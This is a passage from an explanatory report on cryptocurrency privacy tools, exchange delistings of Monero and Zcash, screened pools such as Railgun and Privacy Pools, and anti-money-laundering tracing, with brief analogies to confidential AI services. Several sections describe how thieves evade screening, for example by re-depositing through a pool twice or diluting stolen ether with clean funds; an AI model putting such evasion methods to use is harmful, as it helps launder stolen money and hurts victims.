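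The Dutch court's reasoning poses a greater risk to providers, because the court treated the inability to intervene as a choice. An AI provider could build safeguards without giving up confidentiality, for example by running a classifier inside the TEE, so it could not easily argue that the technology prevented it from intervening. A filter that customers could turn off would resemble Tornado Cash's voluntary record, which restrained only honest users. However, Tornado Cash's only function was to conceal the path of money. A general-purpose model mostly does other things, so a court might find it much harder to conclude that its developer had accepted a particular crime.

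Some legal duties depend on what a provider knows, so they would apply less often if the provider could not read prompts. A provider must report child sexual abuse material only when it actually knows of it, and under the same statute it does not have to search for it. A sealed service with no automated check would therefore have little to report and might not break any law.

Civil suits may be harder to avoid. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge killings can point to what the company saw before it banned the shooter's account. A provider that saw nothing would escape that argument, but plaintiffs could claim that building a service with no way to notice danger was careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI after her son's death, including claims about the app's design. The parties later settled, so the case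 produced no verdict on when an AI product's design is defective.

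## What happened when exchanges dropped privacy coins

Governments can also act against a private currency by stopping exchanges from trading it, without prosecuting its developers. Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through an exchange, so a coin that loses its exchanges becomes harder to use even though it still works. Since 2018, Monero has lost one large market after another. Zcash has lost fewer, mainly because its users can choose whether to hide a payment.

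### Privacy by default and privacy by choice

Monero, launched in April 2014, hides the receiver, the sender and the amount of every transfer. When an employee pays a clinic in Monero, the employee's wallet combines the clinic's public address with a random number to make a one-time address. Only the clinic's wallet can recognise that address and spend from it, so two payments to the same clinic look unrelated on the ledger.

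The wallet hides the sender with a ring signature, which proves that the signer owns one coin in a group without showing which one. Under rules that Monero adopted in 2022, the group consists of the employee's coin and 15 decoys that the wallet picks from the ledger. The signature also produces a tag unique to the employee's coin, so the network can reject a second attempt to spend it, much as Tornado Cash does with its list of used deposits.

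The wallet hides each amount *a* in a commitment, C = xG + aH, where x is a random number and G and H are fixed public points on a curve. Nobody can work out *a* from C, but anyone can add commitments together. The employee's 5 XMR becomes 3 for the clinic and 2 in change. If the wallet picks random numbers so that x = x₁ + x₂, then, ignoring the fee:

xG + 5H = (x₁G + 3H) + (x₂G + 2H)

The network checks that the two sides match to confirm that the employee has not created money. This check does not reveal any of the amounts. A further proof rules out negative amounts. Without it, the employee could split 5 XMR into 1,000 and −995 and spend the 1,000.

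Zcash, which followed in 2016, has two kinds of address, transparent and shielded. A transfer between transparent addresses is as public as a Bitcoin payment. A transfer between shielded addresses uses a zero-knowledge proof, the method Tornado Cash uses, to hide the sender, the receiver and the amount. The sender hides among everyone who has put money into the shielded pool, which can be a much larger group than 16. But the ledger shows the amount whenever money enters or leaves the pool. Zcash does not fix those amounts as Tornado Cash does, so an observer can link a user's deposit to a withdrawal by matching the sums.

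An exchange can therefore accept Zcash only from transparent addresses and trace it as it would bitcoin. With Monero, it can check who the customer is but cannot use the ledger to see where the coins came from. Both currencies have viewing keys that let users show their own records to someone else, but this depends on the user's cooperation.

### The removals

Japan moved first, after thieves stole about $530 million from the exchange Coincheck in January 2018. That June, with the financial regulator pressing exchanges to tighten their controls, Coincheck dropped the privacy coins Monero, Zcash and Dash. South Korea adopted a rule in March 2021 forbidding exchanges to handle coins whose transfers they cannot trace. Dubai's crypto regulator banned "anonymity-enhanced" coins in February 2023, but only those that a company has no means of tracing.

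The largest exchanges followed in 2024. OKX removed all three coins from January 5, saying they did not meet its listing criteria, according to CryptoPolitan's *OKX exchange delists privacy coins, including Monero, Dash, and Zcash*. On February 6, Binance (2024) announced that it would end Monero trading two weeks later and stop withdrawals in May. Binance listed ten factors it considers in such reviews, from trading volume to new regulatory requirements, but did not say which counted against Monero. Customers could no longer buy Monero there to use it, but they could still bet on its price through one futures contract settled in a dollar-linked currency.

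Kraken stopped offering Monero to customers in the European Economic Area that October. MEXC ended direct trading in Monero on November 17, 2026, and KuCoin announced on November 26 that it would do the same on November 30. *Monero's Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) reported that KuCoin cited its own policies and named no regulatory requirement.

From July 10, 2027, Article 79 of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid banks and crypto companies to keep accounts that allow customers to anonymise transactions, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins". The ban does not cover people who hold coins in their own wallets, or companies that supply wallet software but have no access to the money. The regulation takes a similar approach to cash, capping cash payments to businesses at €10,000 but exempting payments between private individuals.

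### Who drew the line between the two coins

Regulators and exchanges have not treated optional privacy consistently.

| Decision | Monero | Zcash |
|---|---|---|
| Coincheck, 2018 | Removed | Removed |
| Dubai, 2023 | Banned unless a company can trace it | Same test, which transparent transfers could pass |
| OKX, January 2024 | Removed | Removed |
| Binance, February 2024 | Removed | Kept |
| Dubai International Financial Centre, 2026 | Banned | Banned |
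| European Union, from July 2027 | Banned | Covered by the definition |

Binance's decision is the clearest case of an exchange treating Monero and Zcash differently. In January 2024 it put both coins on its list of riskier assets under review, and a month later it removed only Monero. By then, Zcash's developers had designed, at Binance's request, a type of address that accepts money only from transparent addresses. Monero had no transparent transfers. Renwick and Gleasure (2026), in *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?*, describe a general pattern: companies facing compliance rules drop coins whose developers do not change the protocol to help them comply.

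Lawmakers have been less willing to make the distinction. The EU regulation defines anonymity-enhancing coins as those with built-in features that make transfer information anonymous "either systematically or optionally", and "optionally" describes Zcash. An exchange might argue that Article 79 bans accounts rather than coins, and that an account limited to transparent transfers does not let anyone hide a transaction. No court has considered that argument, because the ban is not yet in force. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own financial regulator, banned both coins on licensed platforms in 2026.

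Optional privacy has so far kept Zcash on more exchanges, which helped investors buy it when demand surged. Its price rose from about $50 in early September 2025 to more than $600 in early November. Well-known investors had promoted it, and a newer wallet had made shielded payments easier. By November 2025 the shielded pool held about 5 million of roughly 16 million coins, or around 30%, and the rest were as visible as bitcoin. A user who wants privacy has to choose it, and has a smaller group to hide in than if everyone had it by default.

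The share of coins in the pool is also a poor measure of how people spend them. An investor may shield coins once and leave them there for years, which raises the share without hiding any purchase.

### Price and liquidity

Monero's price fell about 30% to a 20-month low on the day Binance announced it would delist the coin, according to CoinDesk's *Binance to Delist Monero Privacy Token; XMR Slides* (2024). Forkast's *Monero sinks as Binance announces delisting* put the price below $120. A fall on the day of an announcement may reflect only panic, and a general slump in cryptocurrency could explain a longer decline.

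Renwick and Gleasure studied the delisting's effect using a synthetic control. They combined other cryptocurrencies in proportions that closely tracked Monero's price before the delisting, then used the same combination to estimate what the price would have been afterwards had Monero not been delisted. By this measure, the delisting cut Monero's price significantly, with no immediate recovery. This is better evidence than the price fall on the day, but it depends on the other coins being a fair comparison, and it concerns price rather than how much people used Monero.

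Monero's price recovered in the longer run. It was $525 on November 26, 2026, before KuCoin's announcement, and fell about 15% to $447 within five hours. That was still almost four times its February 2024 low. Losing Binance, the world's largest exchange, did not destroy demand for Monero, although the price might have risen further if Binance had kept it.

Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, may be a bigger problem. KuCoin was Monero's most active exchange, and its main trading pair handled about $62.6 million in the 24 hours that Belov cites. If that market disappears, someone buying $20 million of Monero will use up the cheapest offers and have to accept increasingly expensive ones, while someone buying $200 will hardly notice.

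### Where users went

ForkLog (2024) reported that Monero's developers responded to Binance by telling users to keep their coins in their own wallets and trade on other exchanges, on decentralised exchanges or through atomic swaps. In an atomic swap, two people trade coins on different blockchains without having to trust each other or a company. Both lock up their coins, and when one person collects the other's coins, the transaction reveals the secret the other person needs to complete the trade. If one person drops out, the other can get their own coins back.

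*Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid, 2025) attributes the recent popularity of decentralised exchanges partly to the delistings. These exchanges have no central owner, so regulators have no company to instruct. They may also be less private than users expect. The researchers found a flaw in Haveno, one of the newer exchanges, that made certain trades detectable and let an observer link transactions on the Monero and Bitcoin blockchains. Victor works for TRM Labs, which sells tracing services to investigators and companies.

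ShapeShift's decision to start checking customers' identities in 2018 gives a rough idea of how quickly Monero users leave when a service becomes less private. Until then, the company had let people swap one cryptocurrency for another without an account. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) compares average daily swaps in the month before the change and the month after.

| Swaps per day | Before | After | Change |
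|---|---|---|---|
| Into Monero | 316 | 62 | −80% |
| Out of Monero | 136 | 47 | −65% |
| Into Zcash | 69 | 43 | −38% |
| Out of Zcash | 164 | 116 | −29% |

Monero and Dash had the largest declines of the eight currencies studied. ShapeShift still offered Monero, so the identity checks alone seem to have driven most of these customers away. The figures do not show whether they were criminals or people who disliked handing over a passport, nor whether they gave up Monero or bought it elsewhere. One month is also a short period in such a volatile market.

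Monthly Monero transactions in 2025 exceeded their 2022 peaks despite the delistings, according to the tracing company TRM Labs. The finding comes from a summary published by MEXC, an exchange that was still trading the coin at the time. Anyone can count Monero transactions, so TRM's commercial interest matters less here than it would for an estimate of crime. The growth is good evidence that Monero survived, but poor evidence that ordinary people kept using it, because one user can make many transactions. In March 2024, for example, the number of transactions jumped suddenly, and researchers suspected that someone was flooding the network with payments to themselves to weaken other people's decoys.

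### Whether higher costs deter criminals

Delisting Monero could hinder even criminals who can still get it, by making the coin impractical for the people they deal with. If a ransomware gang locks a hospital's files and demands payment within three days, the hospital can buy bitcoin on any large exchange but may struggle to find several million dollars' worth of Monero. The gang then has to accept bitcoin, which police can trace, or risk not being paid.

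Ransomware payments fit this account. According to MEXC's summary of the TRM Labs research, criminals prefer Monero, but victims make most payments in bitcoin. CPO Magazine also reported that demands for Monero were rising while bitcoin remained the overwhelming favourite. However, gangs mostly took bitcoin before 2024 too, when Monero was easier to buy. Bitcoin's much larger market may be enough to explain the pattern, even without the delistings.

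Critics reply that delisting mainly stops people who have little at stake. An employee who wants to keep one clinic payment private may give up after learning that this takes a bitcoin purchase, an atomic swap and a new wallet, while a thief with millions to hide has a strong reason to persist. In April 2025, fourteen months after Binance's announcement, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT reported that thieves had stolen 3,520 bitcoin, worth about $330 million, and were converting it into Monero through several instant-swap services. Monero's price briefly rose by about half. The thieves went ahead even though they must have lost a good part of the money by buying so much so quickly.

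Darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods, also kept using Monero after the delistings. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) estimates that before the delistings, one such market, AlphaBay, accounted for about a quarter of Monero's daily transactions at its peak. Archetyp, which accepted only Monero, had handled at least €250 million in sales by the time European police shut it down in June 2025, according to Europol. Its customers mostly bought drugs in small amounts, so even people without a thief's resources could still get Monero.

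Both sides can be right about different criminals, because thin markets are expensive for someone moving hundreds of millions of dollars but barely affect someone spending $50. Renwick and Gleasure conclude that delisting can effectively influence a privacy coin's market performance, but a lower price affects all holders, and they did not measure crime. To do that, researchers would have to compare how much criminals collected and spent before and after a delisting, and Monero's design hides most of this data.

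Delisting may make some crimes harder to solve. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* assumes an investigator who combines the public ledger with records that police have seized or subpoenaed from exchanges and merchants. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) noted that people could easily swap bitcoin for Monero and back again after a short time. A regulated exchange would have a record of the customer's name and the time and amount of each swap, but if people use atomic swaps, no company has a customer file for the police to request. AI providers lose records in the same way when a customer they have turned away downloads an open-weight model.

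## Proving innocence without revealing everything

An exchange that receives money from a mixer usually cannot tell whether the money came from a salary or a theft. Cryptographers have tried to solve this through selective disclosure, in which users prove one fact about their money's origin and keep the rest private. The schemes differ in how much the user has to reveal.

### Opening an account or a single payment

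A viewing key reveals the most. Whoever holds it can read an account's private transactions but cannot spend the money. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on institutional privacy, gives the example of a trading team that requires viewing keys for audits. For an employee whose bank asks about one transfer, the key reveals too much, since the bank would also see unrelated payments, such as one to a clinic. It also proves little about dishonest users, who could keep two accounts and hand over only the key to the innocent one.

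Tornado Cash's compliance tool produces a record that reveals only which deposit funded a particular withdrawal. *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (Buterin, Illum and colleagues, 2024) reports that few people used the tool, because it required them to trust a central intermediary. An exchange that receives the record can leak it, and the user cannot take it back.

They suggest a proof that would convince only its recipient. The employee proves to the bank that at least one of three statements is true: the withdrawal came from a particular deposit, the prover is the bank, or the proof is more than ten seconds old. The bank knows that it did not make the proof and that the proof has only just arrived, so the statement about the deposit must be true. Someone who later sees a leaked copy learns nothing from it, because by then the proof would be valid whichever deposit it named.

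### Railgun's check on deposits

Railgun is a pool on Ethereum whose users can deposit tokens, pay each other privately and withdraw to any address. Outsiders see the deposits and withdrawals but not the payments in between. In May 2023 Railgun adopted a system that lets users prove their money did not come from a known crime, without identifying the deposit.

Railgun's *Private Proofs of Innocence* describes a system in which users wait an hour after making a deposit. During that hour, they can only send the tokens back to the address they came from. The wait gives list providers, who publish lists of bad transactions and addresses, time to update them. If the deposit isn't listed, the wallet automatically creates a zero-knowledge proof of that. When the user pays someone inside the pool, the recipient inherits the proof. If the recipient later sends the tokens to an exchange, the exchange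 can confirm that they came from an accepted deposit but cannot see who made it or who held the tokens in between.

If the deposit is on the list, the user is supposed to be able to withdraw it only publicly, to the original address. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, counted 710 flagged deposits of ether returned this way, about 1.5% of the withdrawals they studied. They did not examine whether the flags were correct, so the figure may include honest people's money.

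Wallets and broadcasters enforce Railgun's check; its contracts do not. Broadcasters submit transactions for users, like Tornado Cash's relayers. According to *Railgun*, a review by L2BEAT, a group that examines Ethereum projects, people who broadcast their own transactions can skip the check. A thief could therefore still withdraw to a new address without a valid proof for the money, and the check would deter that thief only if exchanges asked for proofs.

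### How Privacy Pools works

Privacy Pools uses a list of accepted deposits, called an association set. A user proves that a withdrawal came from some deposit in the set without revealing which one. The set may contain only deposits that someone has approved, or every deposit except those someone has flagged.

Suppose 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, and a company that screens deposits has flagged 20 of the deposits as stolen. The pool stores a commitment for each deposit in a Merkle tree, as Tornado Cash does. The company builds a second tree from the 980 unflagged commitments and publishes its root. To withdraw, a depositor proves that they know the secret numbers behind a commitment C and that C is in both trees. The proof hides C and its place in each tree.

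Both trees have to contain the same commitment. Otherwise, a thief could prove ownership of a stolen deposit and then point to a stranger's commitment in the approved tree, since all commitments are public.

The employee loses very little privacy. An observer guessing at random which deposit was the employee's would have a 1 in 980 chance of being right, instead of 1 in 1,000. A thief whose deposit was flagged cannot make the proof, because the second tree does not contain that deposit. In the design that Buterin and colleagues describe, the thief could still withdraw by using the full list of 1,000. But if every honest user chose the list of 980, anyone could infer that the thief's withdrawal came from one of the 20 flagged deposits.

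The version in use is stricter. According to L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*, every private withdrawal must use the latest list from one company, 0xbow. People whose deposits are not on the list can get their money back at any time, but only publicly and to the address that deposited it.

Users can also deposit and withdraw any amount, which may leave them fewer people to hide among. If the employee withdraws 5 ETH and only 60 approved deposits still hold that much, an observer can rule out the rest.

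Suppose the company learns a month later that one of the 980 approved deposits was also stolen. It can publish a new list of 979. If the thief has not yet withdrawn the money, they can no longer do so privately. If they have, the pool cannot recall it, but an exchange could ask for a new proof against the current list. Honest users could make one if they had kept their secret numbers, but the thief could not. The exchange's check would come too late if the thief had already exchanged the ether for dollars.

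An exchange might also accept money only from a small set of deposits, such as 40 made by customers whose identities certain banks have checked. If the employee's deposit is in the set, the employee can prove that the money came from one of the 40 without revealing which. If it is not, the exchange will refuse the money even though nobody has flagged the deposit. A second exchange might accept a different set of 50 that shares only five deposits with the first. If the employee proves to both exchanges that the same withdrawal came from their sets, and the proofs are public, anyone can narrow its source to those five. Buterin and colleagues still recommend publishing most proofs, so that no screening company gains a monopoly through private access to them. They acknowledge that combining proofs could expose users and that the problem needs more research.

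### Whether honest users will separate themselves

Buterin and colleagues argue that self-interest would be enough to separate honest users from thieves. Honest users give up a little anonymity so that shops and exchanges will accept their money. Thieves would like to do the same but cannot. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because each group reveals itself through its choice. Two of Buterin's co-authors have a stake in the idea. Illum works for Chainalysis, which sells screening tools, and Ameen Soleimani develops Privacy Pools.

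The proof is voluntary in this account, but people may feel pressure to provide one. As more do, exchanges will have more reason to suspect those who don't, including people who object to proving their innocence and people who have lost their secret numbers.

The argument depends heavily on who keeps the list. Buterin and colleagues expected several providers to offer different lists. One might add every deposit after seven days unless it was linked to a theft or sanctions. Another might admit small deposits from anyone who proved they were a real person and had not exceeded a monthly limit. If two countries disagreed about which money is bad, a user could choose a list that satisfied both. Buterin and colleagues oppose designs that let a central body reject deposits, because such designs raise the question of who should control that body.

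In practice, 0xbow has much of that power. On March 11, 2026, it published a list that matched no deposit, which blocked all private withdrawals for two hours. The same day, it revoked its approval of every deposit in fxUSD, a dollar-linked token, and did not restore it for 13 days. The depositors could still withdraw their money, but not privately. L2BEAT warns that 0xbow could also publish a list containing only one person's deposit, which would expose that person's withdrawal. Users can check the list before they withdraw, but the number shown on 0xbow's website comes from a separate feed.

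Flags must also arrive in time. Buterin and colleagues point out that most of the criminal money identified in Tornado Cash came from attacks on other crypto programs, which anyone can see on the ledger. Victims of investment fraud, however, may take months to realise they have lost money. Railgun makes users wait an hour, and 0xbow usually approves deposits within hours, so both are better suited to catching hacks than investment fraud. A longer wait would catch more thieves but also delay every other user.

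The lists are possible only because deposits are public. A confidential AI service hides the prompt from the start, so no outside company could compile a list of harmful prompts. An AI equivalent would have to judge prompts inside the TEE and prove that it had done so.

*zkMixer* (Constantinides and Cartlidge, 2025) describes how thieves might also get around a list by using the pool twice. A thief deposits stolen ether, withdraws it to a new address without a proof of innocence, and deposits it again from that address. Nobody can link the second deposit to the theft, so it stays off the list of bad deposits, and the thief can withdraw with a valid proof.

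This trick fails if the list-keeper refuses money that left the pool without a proof, but that would also penalise honest users who had not made one. The current version of Privacy Pools prevents the first private withdrawal. A thief could make the first private withdrawal from Tornado Cash instead, but 0xbow may ask people who deposit money from Tornado Cash for a separate proof of where it came from.

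Constantinides and Cartlidge propose checking every deposit before it can mix with the others. Their prototype holds new deposits while a group of validators examines them and votes to admit, refund or confiscate each one. Confiscation could return stolen money to its victims, which Railgun and Privacy Pools cannot do. It could also let colluding validators rob honest users, so the people who set up a pool can disable confiscation.

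Finally, exchanges have to accept the proofs, and there is little evidence that they do. Railgun writes that exchanges can check its proofs but does not name one that does. According to Beal and Fisch, American exchanges use risk scores from companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs to decide whether to accept money from an address. Unless those scores take the proofs into account, an exchange may treat an honest user's withdrawal like any other money from a mixer.

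Regulators have not given exchanges much encouragement. The U.S. Treasury's March 2026 report discussed mixers but did not mention proofs of innocence. Large institutions have also mostly avoided privacy tools. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate that only 0.013% of the $1.22 trillion in stablecoins that institutions transferred over two years entered such tools.

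### What users and thieves have done

Railgun is much larger than Privacy Pools. The totals below come from L2BEAT and cover Ethereum's main blockchain up to autumn 2026. The shares of transactions come from Wu and Bear, who put Tornado Cash's share at 25%.

| | Railgun | Privacy Pools |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2021, with screening from 2023 | March 2025 |
| Total deposits | 69,300, worth $2.48 billion | 7,830, worth $29.8 million |
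| Average deposit | About $35,800 | About $3,800 |
| Money in the pool | $110 million | $9.4 million |
| Share of transactions in 2025 | 70% | 5% |

Wu and Bear attribute Railgun's rise to demand for a way to prove that money is clean. That probably explains part of it, but Railgun had other advantages. American sanctions covered Tornado Cash until March 2025, and Railgun handles many more tokens and lets users trade them without leaving the pool.

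The best-known refusal came in February 2025, when Railgun turned away money from a $9.5 million theft from zkLend, a crypto lending service, as DL News' *Crypto privacy software refuses money stolen in $9.5m hack* reported. In April the thief told zkLend that most of the money had since gone to scammers running a fake version of Tornado Cash, according to The Defiant's *Starknet-based zkLend shuts down amid fallout from $10 million exploit*. If that was true, the refusal helped deprive the thief of the money but did not help the victims. zkLend closed in June with $200,000 left to compensate users.

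Other thieves may have got through. Constantinides and Cartlidge write that Railgun relied on a list of addresses under American sanctions, which a sanctioned user could evade by moving money to a new address. L2BEAT also says the default list uses Chainalysis's sanctions data. That doesn't easily explain the zkLend case, because governments rarely sanction a thief within days, so Railgun may sometimes use other information.

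Constantinides and Cartlidge also cite Elliptic's estimate that about 70% of the money that had passed through Railgun came from a single hack. The estimate cannot be true of Railgun today, because 70% of its deposits would be over $1.7 billion, more than the largest crypto theft on record. If the stolen money arrived before May 2023, the estimate is also no evidence of how well the screening works.

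Money from some large thefts has bypassed the screened pools. In April 2026 attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, another crypto service, and moved stolen funds through tools that did not screen deposits. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Flows Through Crypto Privacy Tools* (2026) presents this as evidence that screening keeps criminals away. But $292 million was almost ten times the total ever deposited in Privacy Pools and more than twice what Railgun held that autumn, so the attackers would have struggled to hide it in either pool even without screening.

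AMLBot, which sells compliance services, also argues that users sort themselves by the tokens they choose. More than 99% of the stablecoins that went through Tornado Cash were DAI, which no issuer can freeze. Railgun's users mostly chose USDT and USDC, whose issuers can freeze them. A third service, zkBOB, does not fit this pattern. It has no screening, yet 94.5% of its $1.59 billion was in USDT, whose issuer freezes tokens far more often than USDC's does.

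Better evidence of separation comes from Tornado Cash itself. Wu and Bear found that the share of its depositors whose money came from centralised exchanges fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. They also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. Many ordinary users seem to have left while thieves stayed. The sanctions probably caused much of this, since they gave law-abiding Americans a strong reason to leave whether or not another pool offered proofs. And because Tornado Cash still works, separating the two groups does not by itself stop money laundering.

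Users of the screened pools have less privacy than the mathematics allows. Huseynov and colleagues linked 17.65% of Railgun's ether withdrawals to a deposit using only public data. Some people withdrew to the address they had deposited from, sent money between their deposit and withdrawal addresses, or paid the withdrawal fee from the deposit address. Half of those who reused an address withdrew within a day. A few of the links may be wrong, because two people who pay each other can look like one person with two addresses. But the study used only ordinary computers, and a tracing company with exchange records could probably do better.

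### Letting an authority decrypt

A proof of innocence does little to help investigators once a thief has withdrawn. If they learn a month later that one of the 980 approved deposits was stolen, they know only that the money left in one of many withdrawals. A system could avoid this by encrypting the details of every transaction to a regulator or auditor, one of the options in *Tracing bad funds through shielded pools*. The details would stay hidden from the public, but the regulator could use its key to find the thief's withdrawal, even if nobody suspected it at the time.

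Buterin and colleagues oppose giving anyone this access. If private companies held the keys, a few of them could sell tracing services that nobody else could match, while giving the keys to a public body would require governments to agree on which one. An institution that deserves trust today may later change leaders or come under political pressure. Criminals and hostile states would also have a reason to infiltrate it, and a single mistake could expose everyone.

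A regulator with a decryption key would also have far more power than 0xbow. 0xbow can refuse someone a private withdrawal or shrink the list they hide in, but with an honest list of 980 it cannot see which deposit the money came from. The regulator could look up every user, and users would have no easy way to find out, because decrypting a copy of public data leaves no trace on the ledger.

A stolen key would also expose past records, since a blockchain keeps them permanently. Railgun already has a milder form of this problem. It stores encrypted payment details on Ethereum, and L2BEAT warns that anyone who later breaks the encryption method could read many of them. Privacy Pools stores no encrypted details on the ledger, so it does not have this weakness.

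A system could split the decryption key between, for example, a court and a regulator, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. That would stop a curious employee, but not a government that controlled both. A court could instead order one suspect to hand over a viewing key, which would keep other users' accounts private. But the court would first need to know who the suspect was, which is often what investigators are trying to find out.

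## How anti-money-laundering screening performs

Payment screening by banks and cryptocurrency exchanges is probably the existing system most like misuse monitoring, because in both, private companies search the activity of millions of mostly innocent customers for a few criminals. Payment screening has run for decades and produced millions of reports, but there is little good evidence of how much crime it prevents.

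### The path of a payment

Suppose a customer sends 5 ETH to an American exchange to sell it for dollars. The exchange had to check the customer's identity when they opened the account, and it has also compared their name with the government's sanctions lists. Those lists have included cryptocurrency addresses since 2018, so the exchange can check the sending address too.

The exchange then looks up the address in a tracing company's software, which returns a risk score based on where the money came from. Other software compares the payment with the customer's usual behaviour. If the score is too high, or if someone who normally sells $200 a month suddenly sells $15,000, the system creates an alert.

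An analyst reviews the alert and looks for an innocent explanation. The customer may have sold a car, or put part of a salary through a mixer to keep a payment to a clinic private. Analysts close most alerts at this stage. If the analyst is still suspicious, the exchange files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, usually within 30 days. The exchange is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. According to the U.S. Treasury, financial institutions are experimenting with generative AI to review cases and draft these reports.

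FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search, but nobody has to act on them. A report may go unread for years and become useful only when the police arrest the customer for something else. The exchange seldom learns what happened to a report, so it has little evidence for improving its alerts.

Screening can also fail after it has found a crime. In June 2026 EagleBank agreed to pay about $9.7 million for letting favoured clients run a cheque fraud, according to *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Compliance staff had tried to close the accounts, but senior executives repeatedly overruled them.

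### How tracing scores an address

Tracing software first groups addresses that appear to belong to the same owner. If a Bitcoin transaction spends coins from three addresses, the software groups them on the assumption that one person holds the keys to all three. This method, called co-spending, usually works, but it fails for services like Samourai Wallet that combined several people's coins in one transaction. The software has to recognise and exclude those transactions.

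Change is another clue. A Bitcoin user cannot spend part of a coin, so someone who holds a 10-bitcoin coin and pays a shop 1 bitcoin gets about 9 back, often at a new address. The software has to guess which address belongs to the shop and which to the customer. A wrong guess can send an investigator after the wrong person. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that researchers lack confirmed examples of change to test these guesses against.

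Tracing companies then name the groups of addresses using court documents, leaked data, information from exchanges and test payments to known services. Once they have labelled a group as, say, a darknet market, they can follow money that leaves it.

There are several ways to score that money. Suppose an address holds 9 ETH of salary, receives 1 ETH from a theft and then sends 5 ETH to an exchange. The strictest rule treats all 5 ETH as tainted, because it came from an address that had received stolen money. A proportional rule treats 10%, or 0.5 ETH, as stolen. A first-in, first-out rule treats none of it as stolen, because the salary arrived first. The ledger cannot show which rule is right, because it records a single balance for the address and does not track individual units of ether.

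Exchanges choose their own thresholds, so one may accept a payment that another refuses. The U.S. Treasury found no common technical standards for tracing tools, which often use proprietary methods. Some institutions buy several tools to compare results, but smaller ones may struggle to afford even one.

The labels can also come too late. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's roughly year-old estimate of the money illicit addresses received in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely because the company had since identified more of those addresses. An exchange that relied on the earlier labels would probably have accepted much of the additional $21.9 billion as clean.

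### Following money through a mixer

Mistakes like those that exposed some of Railgun's users often make mixed money partly traceable again, according to *AMLBench* (2026), which reviews earlier studies.

Professional thieves seem to make fewer of the mistakes that link deposits to withdrawals. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025 in which the thieves deposited a total of about $1.1 billion into Tornado Cash or Railgun. The researchers tried three established methods of matching deposits to withdrawals, and none applied to more than 4 of the 27 cases.

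Fu and colleagues then built MixGuard, a detector that does not need to match them. It uses the addresses involved, the money's route before and after the mixer, and the pattern of nearby transactions, then groups the transactions that seem to come from the same theft. In tests on thefts that were not in its training data, 95.76% of the transactions it flagged were part of laundering. In data from January 2026, it found four incidents involving more than $15 million, which the researchers confirmed and reported.

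These results are promising, but the researchers took their cases from public investigations and required evidence of at least one deposit and one withdrawal in each. The test therefore excludes launderers whom nobody had traced out of a mixer, and the detector may do worse against them.

### Wallets tainted by strangers

After the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, pranksters used it to send small sums to other people's wallets, a practice called dusting. The owners could not refuse the money, which tainted their wallets. Within 48 hours, 12 ETH sent this way had reached addresses that controlled more than 9 million ETH.

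The strictest scoring rule would have made all 9 million suspect, while under the proportional rule the tainted share would have averaged about one part in 750,000. Some services used strict rules. Aave, a crypto lending service, for example, temporarily blocked some of the recipients from its website. That September, OFAC said its rules technically covered such transfers, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against recipients who were late in reporting them.

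The proportional rule protects people from dusting, but a thief can exploit it by adding 1 stolen ETH to 99 clean ETH. This reduces the tainted share to 1%, which may be below an exchange's threshold. A minimum tainted amount would protect people from most dusting, although a determined prankster could send more than the minimum.

### The dispute over the Bitcoin Fog evidence

A mistaken score can lead an exchange to refuse a payment, and in a criminal trial the same mistake could help send someone to prison. The government relied partly on Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis, when it prosecuted Roman Sterlingov for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Reactor attributed more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog and traced about 1.28 million bitcoin into them.

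Co-spending accounted for 50.26% of that grouping, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Lighting Up the Darknet* (2025). The rest came from behavioural patterns such as peel chains, in which someone makes a series of payments and moves the change to a new address each time. Outsiders find these methods harder to assess because Chainalysis keeps many of the details confidential.

Sterlingov's lawyers called the tracing "junk science" and argued that Reactor had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Judge Randolph Moss accepted both facts but let the jury hear the evidence. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes what persuaded him. An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' records routinely confirmed Reactor's results. Reactor had correctly identified addresses in undercover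 transactions with Bitcoin Fog, and Sterlingov had acknowledged that it correctly linked the mixer to his accounts. A cooperating defendant in a confidential case had reviewed a group of addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.

That last figure comes from a single review. If it applied to Bitcoin Fog, roughly 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrongly attributed. That would barely affect an estimate of how much money the mixer handled, but it could ruin someone whose only connection to a crime was one of those addresses. Prosecutors had used Reactor mainly to show the scale of the mixer's business, and Moss called it a "minor witness" in a case that also included forum posts, IP addresses and material found on Sterlingov. He said relying on it to attribute a single address would be "very different".

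Moss barred Sterlingov from reviewing detailed material about the tracing methods, so only his lawyers could see it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*. Anyone can check a trace against the public ledger. Investigators also repeated theirs with another company's software and, for five addresses, by hand. But a defendant who cannot see how the software reached its result may struggle to tell his lawyers where it went wrong.

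ChainArgos, another tracing company, told the appeals court in September 2025 that some of the trial evidence involved addresses outside Chainalysis's own groups of Bitcoin Fog addresses. That account comes from *Roman Sterlingov*, a page that campaigns for Sterlingov's pardon. Chainalysis filed a brief supporting the government. The appeals court accepted the forensic evidence.

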